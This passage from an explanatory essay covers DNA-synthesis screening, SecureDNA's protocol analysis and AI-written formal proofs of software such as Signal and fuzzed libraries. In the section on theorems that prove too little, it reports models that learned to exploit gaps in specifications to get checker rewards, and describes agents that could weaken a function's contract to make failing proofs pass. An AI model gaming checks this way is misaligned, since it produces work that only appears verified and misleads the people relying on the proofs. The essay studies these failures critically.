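supplier computes   18^3  → 13
check:              3^5   → 13
```

Raising to the power of 3 at the end cancels raising to the power of 4 at the start, because powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps and 4 × 3 is one more than 11. The keyserver receives only the number 12. A sequence with h = 2 would also have produced 12 if b had been 10, and every other possible order has some b that would do the same. So nobody can work out the order from 12 alone, however powerful their computer. The guarantee that the order stays hidden from the database is weaker, because it relies on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. The real system uses enormous numbers and splits k among several keyservers.

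### A flaw outside the proof

Cryptographers had already proved this method secure in the abstract. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) examined the messages the working system sends. No adequate description of these existed, so the team reconstructed them partly from about 64,000 lines of source code.

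They modelled three exchanges: the one in which supplier and server identify each other, an ordinary screening request, and a request from a customer with permission to order certain hazardous sequences. Their tool, CPSA, is based on the same assumptions about attackers and encryption as Tamarin, and searches for every essentially different way an exchange can unfold. If a security goal holds in all of them, it is proved for the model.

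The team proved that an ordinary request keeps the order secret, and judged that it would stay secret even if the TLS connection failed. They also proved that a supplier can be sure which server it is dealing with. However, the servers had no reliable way to tell who was contacting them, although SecureDNA's developers had intended the two sides to identify each other. This weakened the limits on how many queries a supplier can make, which help to keep the hazard list secret. Sherman and colleagues rated the risk as low because an attacker would first have to corrupt or impersonate a server, and SecureDNA monitors for suspicious activity.

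The mistake resembled the one in the tenth draft of TLS 1.3, where a signature covered too little of the conversation. In the team's fix, each side signs a summary that identifies both parties and the session. The team proved that the fix works in both directions, and SecureDNA adopted it in version 1.1.0 by changing about five lines of code.

A second weakness was that the database's answer was not tied to the particular query. The software's other settings prevented anyone from exploiting this. Version 1.1.0 also added an optional mode in which the database signs a record containing a fingerprint of the query and the answer. A supplier can keep the record as evidence that it screened the order. The mode could also fix the second weakness, but Sherman and colleagues had not analysed it.

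Sherman and colleagues still called SecureDNA the most promising screening system when they presented the work in February 2026. Their theorems cover SecureDNA's messages. They did not check the Rust code for implementation errors the way Ho and colleagues checked SymCrypt, or review the biology behind the hazard list.

### Nobody can fully specify "dangerous"

Even perfect code and protocols would establish only the first of these two statements:

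```
if x is on the hazard list,    the system refuses x without a permit
if x could cause serious harm, the system refuses x without a permit
```

DNA has no equivalent of the `i < n` test that the buffer routine used to check whether a write was safe. Whether a sequence could cause harm depends on what the resulting protein does, which organism carries it and how the human body responds, and biologists can't calculate all of this from the sequence. They can only list the sequences they already recognise as dangerous and others that look similar.

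Software that refused every order would satisfy both statements, but a useful system must also let harmless orders through. Proving that it does requires the same missing definition. Without that definition, developers have to balance missed dangers against false alarms. Suppose one order in a million is malicious, and the software catches 97% of malicious orders but also flags 1% of harmless ones. For every million orders, staff would have to investigate about 10,000 harmless ones to have a 97% chance of finding the malicious one.

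AI makes lists of known dangers less reliable. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, describes a Microsoft-led study that used AI design software to create altered versions of proteins of concern and tested whether suppliers' screening tools recognised the altered sequences. The tools missed thousands. After updates by the researchers and the tools' developers, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. The designs were computer predictions, so it is unclear how the proteins would behave in reality.

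The original tools could have matched their specifications perfectly and still missed these sequences, because the specifications didn't count them as dangerous. The repair was the kind of patch that Ammann hopes proof will make unnecessary elsewhere. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), a follow-up by Horvitz, who co-wrote the study, reports that the updated tools performed well but still considers it urgent to develop other approaches to screening. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert says the harder problem is predicting which proteins that don't exist yet would be dangerous.

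Another possibility is to stop defining danger by sequence. In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) points out that synthetic cells range from chemical mixtures that can't reproduce to systems with their own genome, so they don't fit neatly into lists of organisms. Tucholski would also consider a system's properties, intended use and setting. These criteria would help a human reviewer, but they are even harder to turn into a theorem. An order for DNA doesn't include the customer's intended use, just as a command to stop pump 3 doesn't include the water level.

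### Who has to screen?

Experts estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, according to ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). This estimate is weakly supported, as it probably derives from a claim by the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen, that they have about 80% of the world's production capacity. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) reported that claim but described the true percentages as unknown. Capacity is also a poor guide to the number of suppliers an attacker could try. IBBIS, a non-profit that works on screening, has identified more than 700 companies in 81 countries that provide synthetic DNA or RNA, including resellers and makers of benchtop machines, according to a copy of its page on the Longterm Wiki.

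Even a perfect screening system at one DNA supplier protects nobody if the attacker can buy the same sequence from another. In this respect, screening is closer to a licensing law than to hardening such as a verified firewall, which protects its owner whatever anyone else does. Screening also costs money, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes that companies that skip it gain a commercial advantage.

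IFP is more optimistic about partial coverage. It thinks screening by roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would meaningfully reduce the risk, provided that attackers can't tell which suppliers don't screen. An attacker choosing at random would have a one-in-five chance of picking a supplier that doesn't screen, but would risk discovery with every order. That could deter many people, although it is much weaker than a proof that no input succeeds.

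On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of at least 50 units, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and institutions that break it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

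The policy requires "verified" screening software, which here means software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. It does not require a mathematical proof. NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and send testers to try to defeat the checks. Its work depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

Privately funded buyers remain outside the policy, and no American law yet requires every supplier to screen. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would extend the duty to all suppliers selling to American customers, as AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* explains. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid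 Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

Benchtop machines are a harder problem. The new policy applies only to new machines, and it encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require them to. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many already in use. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on DNA screening, but they accept that screening may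 become less reliable as technology advances. They are now starting a programme to secure live pathogens and laboratory services as well.

Gronvall also points out that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Natural outbreaks, such as those that start when a virus jumps from an animal to a person, don't involve an order that a supplier's software could refuse.

### Defences that don't need to recognise the pathogen

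Air filters work without any definition of a dangerous sequence, because they trap particles whatever genes those particles contain. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of virus in the air is roughly the amount that infected people breathe out per hour divided by the volume of clean air supplied per hour. A standard model of airborne infection then gives each person's risk as:

```
risk = 1 − e^(−d),   where d is proportional to the virus inhaled
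```

Suppose a day in a badly ventilated office carries a 40% risk, which means d ≈ 0.51. Filters that quadruple the supply of clean air reduce d to about 0.13 and the risk to 12%.

A defence that fails 12% of the time can be very valuable against an epidemic, though it would be useless as a bounds check, because an attacker would choose an input that fails. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once all the defences together prevent more than two-thirds of infections. Filters that prevented 40% of infections would reduce the three to 1.8, and masks, vaccines and isolation would then have to prevent only about 45% of the remainder. Buterin's imaginary pandemic of 2042 ends through several such imperfect measures. But filters in offices and schools don't protect people at home or stop diseases that spread through water or insect bites.

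Disease surveillance gives people time to use the other defences. If cases double every five days, an outbreak detected 20 days sooner is one-sixteenth of the size. Hospitals can test patients for known diseases, and laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. Sequencing wastewater this way doesn't require a complete list of dangers, but somebody still has to work out whether an unfamiliar sequence matters. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the Covid pandemic as a stress test that existing monitoring systems failed, and includes detection and response alongside prevention.

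Vaccines protect people wherever they go, but most work only against particular pathogens, so developers often have to wait until they know what is spreading. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. AI might shorten this delay. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for at least as much attention to how AI can improve biological defences as to how it threatens them. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also help against natural pandemics. Verified software could support that work by keeping hospitals, vaccine factories and sequencing laboratories running if somebody attacked their computers during an outbreak.

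## How much proof can AI now write, and at what cost?

Hospitals, vaccine factories and water companies run far more software than anyone has ever verified, mainly because proofs used to take specialists years. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* offers a rule for estimating the work. If a reference project of L lines took P person-years to verify, a project of n lines should take E person-years:

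```
E = P × (n/L)² / s
```

Here s is the speed-up from AI, so s = 10 means that the same work takes a tenth of the time. The reference project is seL4, which has 10,000 lines of code and took 20 person-years to verify. If effort grows with the square of program size, a program of 100,000 lines would take 20 × 10² = 2,000 person-years without AI, or 200 with s = 10. Linux, which has about 40 million lines, would take 320 million person-years without AI.

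Because of the square, a faster prover helps less than one might expect. Solving for n gives:

```
n = L × √(E × s / P)
```

A tenfold speed-up lets the same team verify a program only 3.2 times as large. The article took 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort of writing the Linux kernel, as the most effort anyone would plausibly devote to verification. That would be enough to verify about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold speed-up. The article put the most plausible speed-ups over the next few years at 3 to 10 times, unless there was a major effort to do better. It therefore recommended verifying small, widely used programs such as the SQLite database.

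The evidence that effort grows with the square of code size is weak. The article starts from the same rule as Heiser, that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of its specification, and this rule fitted CertiKOS poorly. It then assumes that effort is proportional to the length of the proof, and that the length of the specification is proportional to the length of the code. The evidence for the assumption about specifications comes from components of seL4, and the assumption can't hold for some theorems. For example, "This program never crashes" is one sentence however long the program is. The rule also leaves out the effort of writing the specification, which mattered less when the proof took so much more effort.

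### What models could prove before

Galois, a formal methods company, tried Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on proofs when the agent was new. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code completed many complex steps by itself, which surprised the author, but still needed an expert as its "project manager".

In 2025 a group that included Max Tegmark published a much larger test, the vericoding benchmark, with 12,504 specifications. For each one, a model has to write a program and prove that the program meets it. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The three languages had different sets of tasks, and they also differ in how much they automate. Dafny and Verus pass routine steps to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to write more of the proof.

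The newest scores on this benchmark suggest no large improvement. A 2026 retest on part of the Lean set found that closed American models did about as well as before when they answered without extended reasoning, and open-weight models did slightly better. How people use a model seems to matter more. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* compares two methods with the same underlying model on a pilot set of vericoding tasks. The model solved 46.2% of the tasks when it read the checker's error messages and tried again, and 69.2% when it also split each proof into smaller goals and revised them separately.

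Most of these tasks are short exercises. The thesis also introduces Dalek-Bench, whose tasks require proofs about a cryptography library that Signal uses. Early results on it, in May 2026, were weak.

### Fuzz tests as theorems

In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The libraries were all already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software. To fuzz a library, somebody first writes a short test program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to part of the library, such as its image decoder.

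The researchers used 239 of these tests as specifications. In simplified form, each theorem is:

```
for every string d shorter than 64 MB,
if the compiled test program starts with d as its input,
then it exits normally
```

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. An assertion is a check a programmer writes into the code, such as "decompressing the compressed data gives back the original". The theorem also covers any such checks in a test.

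A proof has to deal with strings of every length at once. It does this with invariants, like the one for the token's balances. Take a loop that copies the input into a buffer:

```
i := 0
while i < len:
    out[i] := in[i]
    i := i + 1
```

With a large input, this loop runs tens of millions of times, but a proof in three short steps covers every repetition. The invariant is that i ≤ len whenever the program reaches the top of the loop. It holds at the start, when i = 0. If it holds at the top and the loop runs again, the test has passed, so i < len, and i is still at most len after the program adds 1. Every write therefore goes to a position below len, which is safe if `out` has at least len cells.

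Claude had to do this for programs compiled to RISC-V machine code. There, i and len are numbers in two of the processor's registers, and the proof must also show that no other instruction in the loop changes them, which makes proofs long. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or 33 lines per instruction, and the whole project came to about 180 million lines. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines, which may include drafts that Claude threw away.

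As with seL4's binary proofs, nobody has to trust the compiler. Nobody has to rewrite an old library in a language designed for proofs either.

While attempting the proofs, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These repairs are probably the most useful result for anyone who runs these libraries today, because they work on every processor. Category Labs saw something similar when it asked models to prove its code correct rather than review it.

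The team ran two further experiments on whether code behaves correctly, not only whether it crashes. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its compression format. This proof covers code that Linux already contains, whereas the earlier Lean version of zlib was a new program that people would have to adopt. In the second, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. To check the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

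### What the no-crash theorems leave out

A test usually runs only part of a library. The theorem doesn't apply if an application calls a function that the test never calls, or calls the same functions in a different order. The model of the computer is also simpler than a real one, with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, and no faulty hardware or dynamic linking (the usual practice of loading shared libraries when a program starts).

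A program can also exit normally after showing one customer's photos to another. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof that those failures never happen therefore doesn't rule out logic bugs. Anthropic tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best, but such a search can't guarantee that none remain.

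Anthropic sells Claude and Theorem sells verification, so both have a commercial interest in the result. That interest matters less than it would in an ordinary product test, because Rocq checks every proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it. But the companies chose which property to prove, and it was one that needs almost no new specification.

### Signal, down to the instructions

The Signal Shot project had set out in April to connect a proof about Signal's protocol with proofs about its code. In November Google DeepMind did this for one-to-one messaging by another route. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a system that works in four stages:

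1. A person and an AI agent write the specifications together in Lean, and the person approves them.
2. A formal model defines what each instruction of a 64-bit Arm processor does.
3. A team of AI agents writes the proofs without human help.
4. Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved statement.

The theorems guarantee far more than that the code won't crash. They cover authentication, which means that a message comes from the person it appears to come from, and forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the keys today can't read earlier messages. They also cover post-compromise security, which means that after such a theft the conversation becomes private again once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys. Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect security guarantees for a protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

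The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that the agents marked roughly 1% of the code for closer human review. As a check, the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the system proved that each version violated a security theorem. This is reassuring because a theorem too weak to be meaningful would also have held for the faulty versions. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew about both in advance.

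The proofs cover a small command-line program built with Signal's library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, side channels and key generation among the things left out. Protection against future quantum computers has weaker support than the rest. The team proved it only for the opening handshake, and only in a model that treats encryption as perfect. The proofs that treat encryption more realistically assume the attacker has an ordinary computer.

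These results also allow a crude test of the square law. *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) gives the size of the code as 560 kilobytes. If that means compiled code, it holds about 140,000 instructions of four bytes each. That is nearly eight times as many as in the 18,000-instruction program from the Anthropic study, so the square law predicts a proof about 60 times as long, or 36 million lines. The actual proof is 11 times as long, although its theorems are much harder. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a lower figure for the proof's length, over three million lines, perhaps because it counts only part of the work. That would make the proof only about five times as long.

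The two projects suggest that proof length grows roughly in proportion to program size. They can't establish a new law, because there are only two of them and they used different proof checkers, processors and theorems, but the old law had about as much evidence. If effort also grows in proportion to program size, the formula becomes E = P × (n/L) / s. A program of 100,000 lines then takes 20 person-years with s = 10, instead of 200.

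### The processors people own

Few water companies or hospitals run RISC-V machines. Most servers and desktop computers have x86 processors, made by Intel and AMD, and most Linux programs on them use the standard library glibc. The Anthropic study used musl, a simpler alternative.

According to *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V before a C program reaches its own first line. glibc also picks routines optimised for the particular processor. A proof has to cover everywhere each jump can lead, and the musl routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions, four of which are jumps. On the processor the team used, the glibc version has 316 instructions, 45 of which are jumps.

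Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 began work in mid-September 2026 and published their first results on 30 October. The results include what Leip believes is the first published machine-checked proof to follow an x86 program with glibc from the moment Linux starts it until it ends. The program reads input, reserves memory and writes output, so it uses much of what larger programs need.

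The theorem establishes that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way, which is weaker than proving that the program works. A run may still crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up, though the theorem limits what the program could do before then. It also assumes one particular model of processor, a single thread, no dynamic linking and a kernel that never refuses a request for memory. Leip calls the release a research preview. It shows that x86 proofs are possible, but nobody has yet repeated the work on 123 libraries for the machines that most people use.

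### The price of a proof

People wrote about 165,000 lines of the original seL4 proof in 20 person-years, or roughly 8,000 lines per person per year. AlphaProof Code's paper has nine authors. If all nine worked on Signal full time for the four weeks, they spent 0.7 person-years and produced over nine million lines per person per year, more than a thousand times the seL4 rate. AI proofs tend to be long-winded, and the calculation ignores the time spent building the tools, but even if nine-tenths of the lines are unnecessary, the speed-up exceeds 100 times. The forecast speed-up of 3 to 10 times now looks much too low for writing proofs.

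The computing cost is harder to estimate. One indication comes from pure mathematics, where Claude recently produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean. Claude used about six billion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write), or about 460 per line. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, the proof would cost $60,000.

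At the same rate, a 600,000-line proof about one of the fuzz tests would cost about $2,800. Proofs about machine code may well need more or fewer tokens per line, so this estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Still, it is closer to a specialist's pay for a week than for the years such a proof would once have taken. A volunteer who maintains a library may not have $2,800, though, and most of the benefit would go to companies that use the library for free.

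### Who writes the specification?

In each of the large successes of 2026, the researchers began with a good idea of what to prove. "Exits normally" is a sensible requirement for any program, other people had already written the 239 tests, and cryptographers had spent years stating precisely what Signal's protocol should guarantee.

Cryptographic functions also have exact published standards. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library by long-time maintainers of cryptographic software, takes advantage of this. AI wrote all of the library's cryptography in assembly language for six processor families, along with proofs that each routine matches its specification and that its running time doesn't depend on secrets. The developers let the AI optimise the code as aggressively as it can, since any mistake will break the proof. AI also wrote the specifications, but people had to review them.

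Most software has nothing comparable to start from. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before proving anything, somebody must decide whether the goal is memory safety, first-come-first-served order or a guarantee that the parts never block each other. They must also decide which operations happen in one indivisible step and what happens when memory runs out. A hospital's prescription system would raise many more questions, some of which need medical knowledge to answer.

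Even experts take a long time to write precise statements. When mathematicians set out to check a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze in Lean, a team took a month to translate just the statement of the key intermediate result, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*.

People also need time to review the specifications. AlphaProof Code's proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, and a mistake in any of them could undermine the result. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, which is longer than the whole project took. Much of this review has to be done only once, because the definition of an Arm processor will serve for every later program, though the statements about Signal will not.

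AI writes specifications well for simple problems but less well for harder material. ScienceToStartup summarises an evaluation of Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of short programming problems in Lean. Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems, and the benchmark's stricter scoring accepted 81.3%. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

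AI-written models of real systems go wrong in similar ways. In another test that Tolmach and Klaus describe, an AI modelled ZooKeeper, software that helps groups of servers agree with each other. Its model kept every vote a server had cast, whereas the real program replaces a server's old vote with its new one. If a server switched candidates, the model would count both votes. A proof about that model could be valid and still not apply to ZooKeeper. Models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

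### Theorems that prove too little

Philipp barred AI agents from weakening an approved specification, but an agent can still exploit one that was weak when people approved it. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list of positive numbers, and the specification requires only this:

```
for every i, result ≥ list[i]
```

A program that adds up the list meets this specification. For the list 3, 7, 2 it returns 12, which is at least as large as every number in the list. The specification is missing the requirement that the result must be in the list.

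*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* shows how readily models learn to exploit gaps in specifications. The thesis describes training open-source models in Dafny by rewarding them whenever the checker accepted their program. The share of accepted programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had often exploited such gaps instead of solving the problems. After the worst tasks were removed, a new round of training, in which the models could also correct their errors over several turns, raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The final rate was lower than in the first round, which can happen when a benchmark improves.

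A theorem can also be completely empty. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench, which gave AI systems a deliberately false piece of arithmetic: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. One system translated the claim into Lean like this:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ restricts x to whole numbers from 0 upwards, so the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none is 5. The assumption `h` can therefore never be true, and Lean will accept a proof that the answer is 51, 45 or any other number. Similarly, a proof that a program is secure whenever its input is shorter than zero bytes would not show that the program is secure on any real input, because no input is that short.

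Some of these problems are easy to catch. One case that satisfies the assumptions shows that they aren't impossible to meet. Planting bugs, as the AlphaProof team did, exposes theorems so weak that they hold even when a bug is present. A second AI can act as a reviewer, but in a study of specifications for Verus, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

A reader can trust the 13 million lines of proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after checking very little, because the theorem's statement fits on one line and people have agreed on what it means for centuries. Program specifications vary enormously in how easy they are to check, so the length of a proof is a bad measure of how much it establishes.

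### When the code changes

Programmers change most software every week, and a proof applies only to the version it was written for. This used to be one of the main objections to verification, because each new feature could break old proofs and a specialist had to repair them.

Engineers limit the damage by giving each function a contract, which states what the function may assume and what it must achieve. The copying loop's contract might be:

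```
assumes:  out has at least len cells
achieves: the first len cells of out equal the input
```

If a programmer rewrites the loop to run faster, only the proof about the loop needs replacing. The proofs about functions that call this code depend on its contract, which hasn't changed. The computer then rechecks all the proofs, and an AI agent can work on any that fail, using the checker's description of the failed step. Microsoft's SymCrypt will test this in practice, because its Rust code is still changing, according to slides from Lean's developers.

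Proofs about compiled programs are more fragile, because a new version of the compiler can choose different registers or reorder instructions even when the source code has not changed. The proof then needs repair for every release and every type of processor. At a few thousand dollars per repair, this would be affordable for a popular library that publishes a new version a few times a year, but not for software that changes every day.

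Some repairs also need a human decision. Suppose a programmer makes the copying loop add a zero after the last byte, as C programs often do to mark the end of a piece of text. The function now writes len + 1 cells, so its old proof fails. An agent can make the proof pass again by changing the contract to require len + 1 cells. The checker will then reject any caller that doesn't supply the extra cell. But if the function belongs to a public library, most of its callers are in other people's unverified programs. Those programs still pass a buffer of len cells, so the function writes the zero just past the end of it.

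## Where do verified systems still fail?

A library function can write one byte past the end of a stranger's buffer while every proof about the function remains valid. This is possible because theorems about programs have the following form:

```
if the assumptions hold, then the program meets its specification
```

A verified program can still do harm if the specification permits the harm, if an assumption is false, or if nobody really checked the proof, and all three have happened.

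### Rules that nobody wrote down

*Pre-QED* (2026) gives a small example of a specification that covers too little. A library function copies the next 64 bytes of some data and records its position. It limits each copy to the total size of the data instead of the amount left. The library's fuzz test reads only once, from position 0, where the two limits are the same, so the proof that this test never crashes is valid for every input up to 64 MB. But if an application reads twice from 100 bytes of data, the second read starts at position 64 and copies 64 bytes when only 36 are left, so the other 28 come from whatever lies next in memory.

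The remedy is to prove that the library is safe for every permitted sequence of calls. An attempt at that proof would fail here and expose the bug, but someone must first specify which sequences are permitted.

Logic bugs are harder still to find, because no general test can recognise a wrong answer, which Donaldson and other testers call the oracle problem. The December 2026 study by Anthropic, described in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026), measured how well AI finds such bugs. The researchers took 21 known logic bugs from a database, an image library and two compression libraries, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code. In half the trials, they also told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow. The model had three attempts per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. It succeeded if any input made the repaired and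 unrepaired versions behave differently.

| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model argues informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which analyses many inputs at once | 0 | 2 confirmed, out of 13 suspected |

The two best methods were about twice as effective, or better, when given the rule, so it is worth writing down what a program should do even if nobody proves that the program does it. Newer models are also better at inferring the rules. When reviewing the code without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory of old bug reports can't explain all of this ability, because the researchers also found previously unknown bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, a security component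 for chips called Caliptra, and the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

The scoring relied on a repaired version for comparison. Nobody has such a version for a new bug, so a person still has to decide whether the behaviour is wrong.

### Code outside the proof

In November 2025 the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux, the partly verified library that Signal and Firefox use, could produce different keys on different computers from the same starting number. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces the fault to libcrux's substitute for a processor instruction that speeds up the SHA-3 hash function on some Arm chips. On chips without the instruction, the substitute, which no proof covered, shifted bits incorrectly and corrupted the hash. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*,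 Bhargavan (2026) admits writing the substitute and testing it only on newer machines, which never ran it.

Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, a company that audits cryptography, then examined libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Both come from Bhargavan's company Cryspen, which Kobeissi calls CE Labs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises Kobeissi's five types of failure, which the following bugs illustrate:

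| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific code behaves differently from the model | The SHA-3 substitute gave wrong results on some Arm chips |
| Code that calls verified functions omits a check | A malformed message crashed the program, because the calling code didn't handle an error that the verified function had correctly returned |
| The specification lacks a rule that some applications need | Anyone could turn a valid signature into a second valid one, which Bitcoin's rules forbid |
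| Code that joins verified parts contains a mistake | Key generation altered the starting number before hashing it instead of afterwards, which lost 5 bits of randomness |
| The specification or proof is wrong | A proof claimed that numbers up to 4,095 fit in a single bit |

Another bug, in the hpke-rs library, was a wrap-around error like the one in the buffer example. The library numbered messages with a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. Repeating a number under the same key can expose the messages' contents. A pumping station sending one message a second would take 136 years to repeat a number, but a server sending 1,000 a second would take 50 days.

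Bhargavan replies that bugs have clustered in unverified code for a decade, while large verified components have stayed free of them. HACL\*, the older library Bhargavan helped develop, contains about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified supporting C. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but errors in the supporting code were more common. If that record is complete, most of the known bugs came from just over 1% of the code. This is good evidence that the proofs worked and that reviewers are most likely to find bugs in the supporting code.

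The first remedy is to state exactly what the proof covers. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but Amazon states which parts it has verified, reruns the proofs after every change and records which proofs hold on which processors. This stops users from relying on guarantees they don't have, though it doesn't remove bugs from the unverified parts.

The second is to verify more of the code, which AI has made much cheaper. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that wrote the internal specifications and proofs for existing cryptographic code in 11.4 hours for $467, after people had supplied the main requirements. But those proofs cover only the portable version of the code, not the faster processor-specific versions, where libcrux's faulty substitute was. Proofs about compiled programs, such as Google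 DeepMind's for Signal, can cover processor-specific code too.

### Errors in the layer beneath

CompCert's proof covers the translation of C into assembly language, a readable form of a processor's instructions, so it depends on a model of what those instructions do. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other C compilers on randomly generated programs. In one error they found, which Buterin quotes, CompCert put −44,432 into a 16-bit field of a PowerPC instruction for reserving memory. The field can hold only −32,768 to 32,767. The model set no limit because CompCert's developers expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject numbers that did not fit.

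Buterin also mentions a later error in a version of CompCert for KVX processors. The proof covered an instruction called "nand", but the unverified code that printed the compiler's output wrote "and", which gives the opposite answer for every bit. Random testing found this error too.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless considered CompCert a striking success. They found hundreds of bugs in other compilers, but in about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert, they found no wrong translation by its verified parts.

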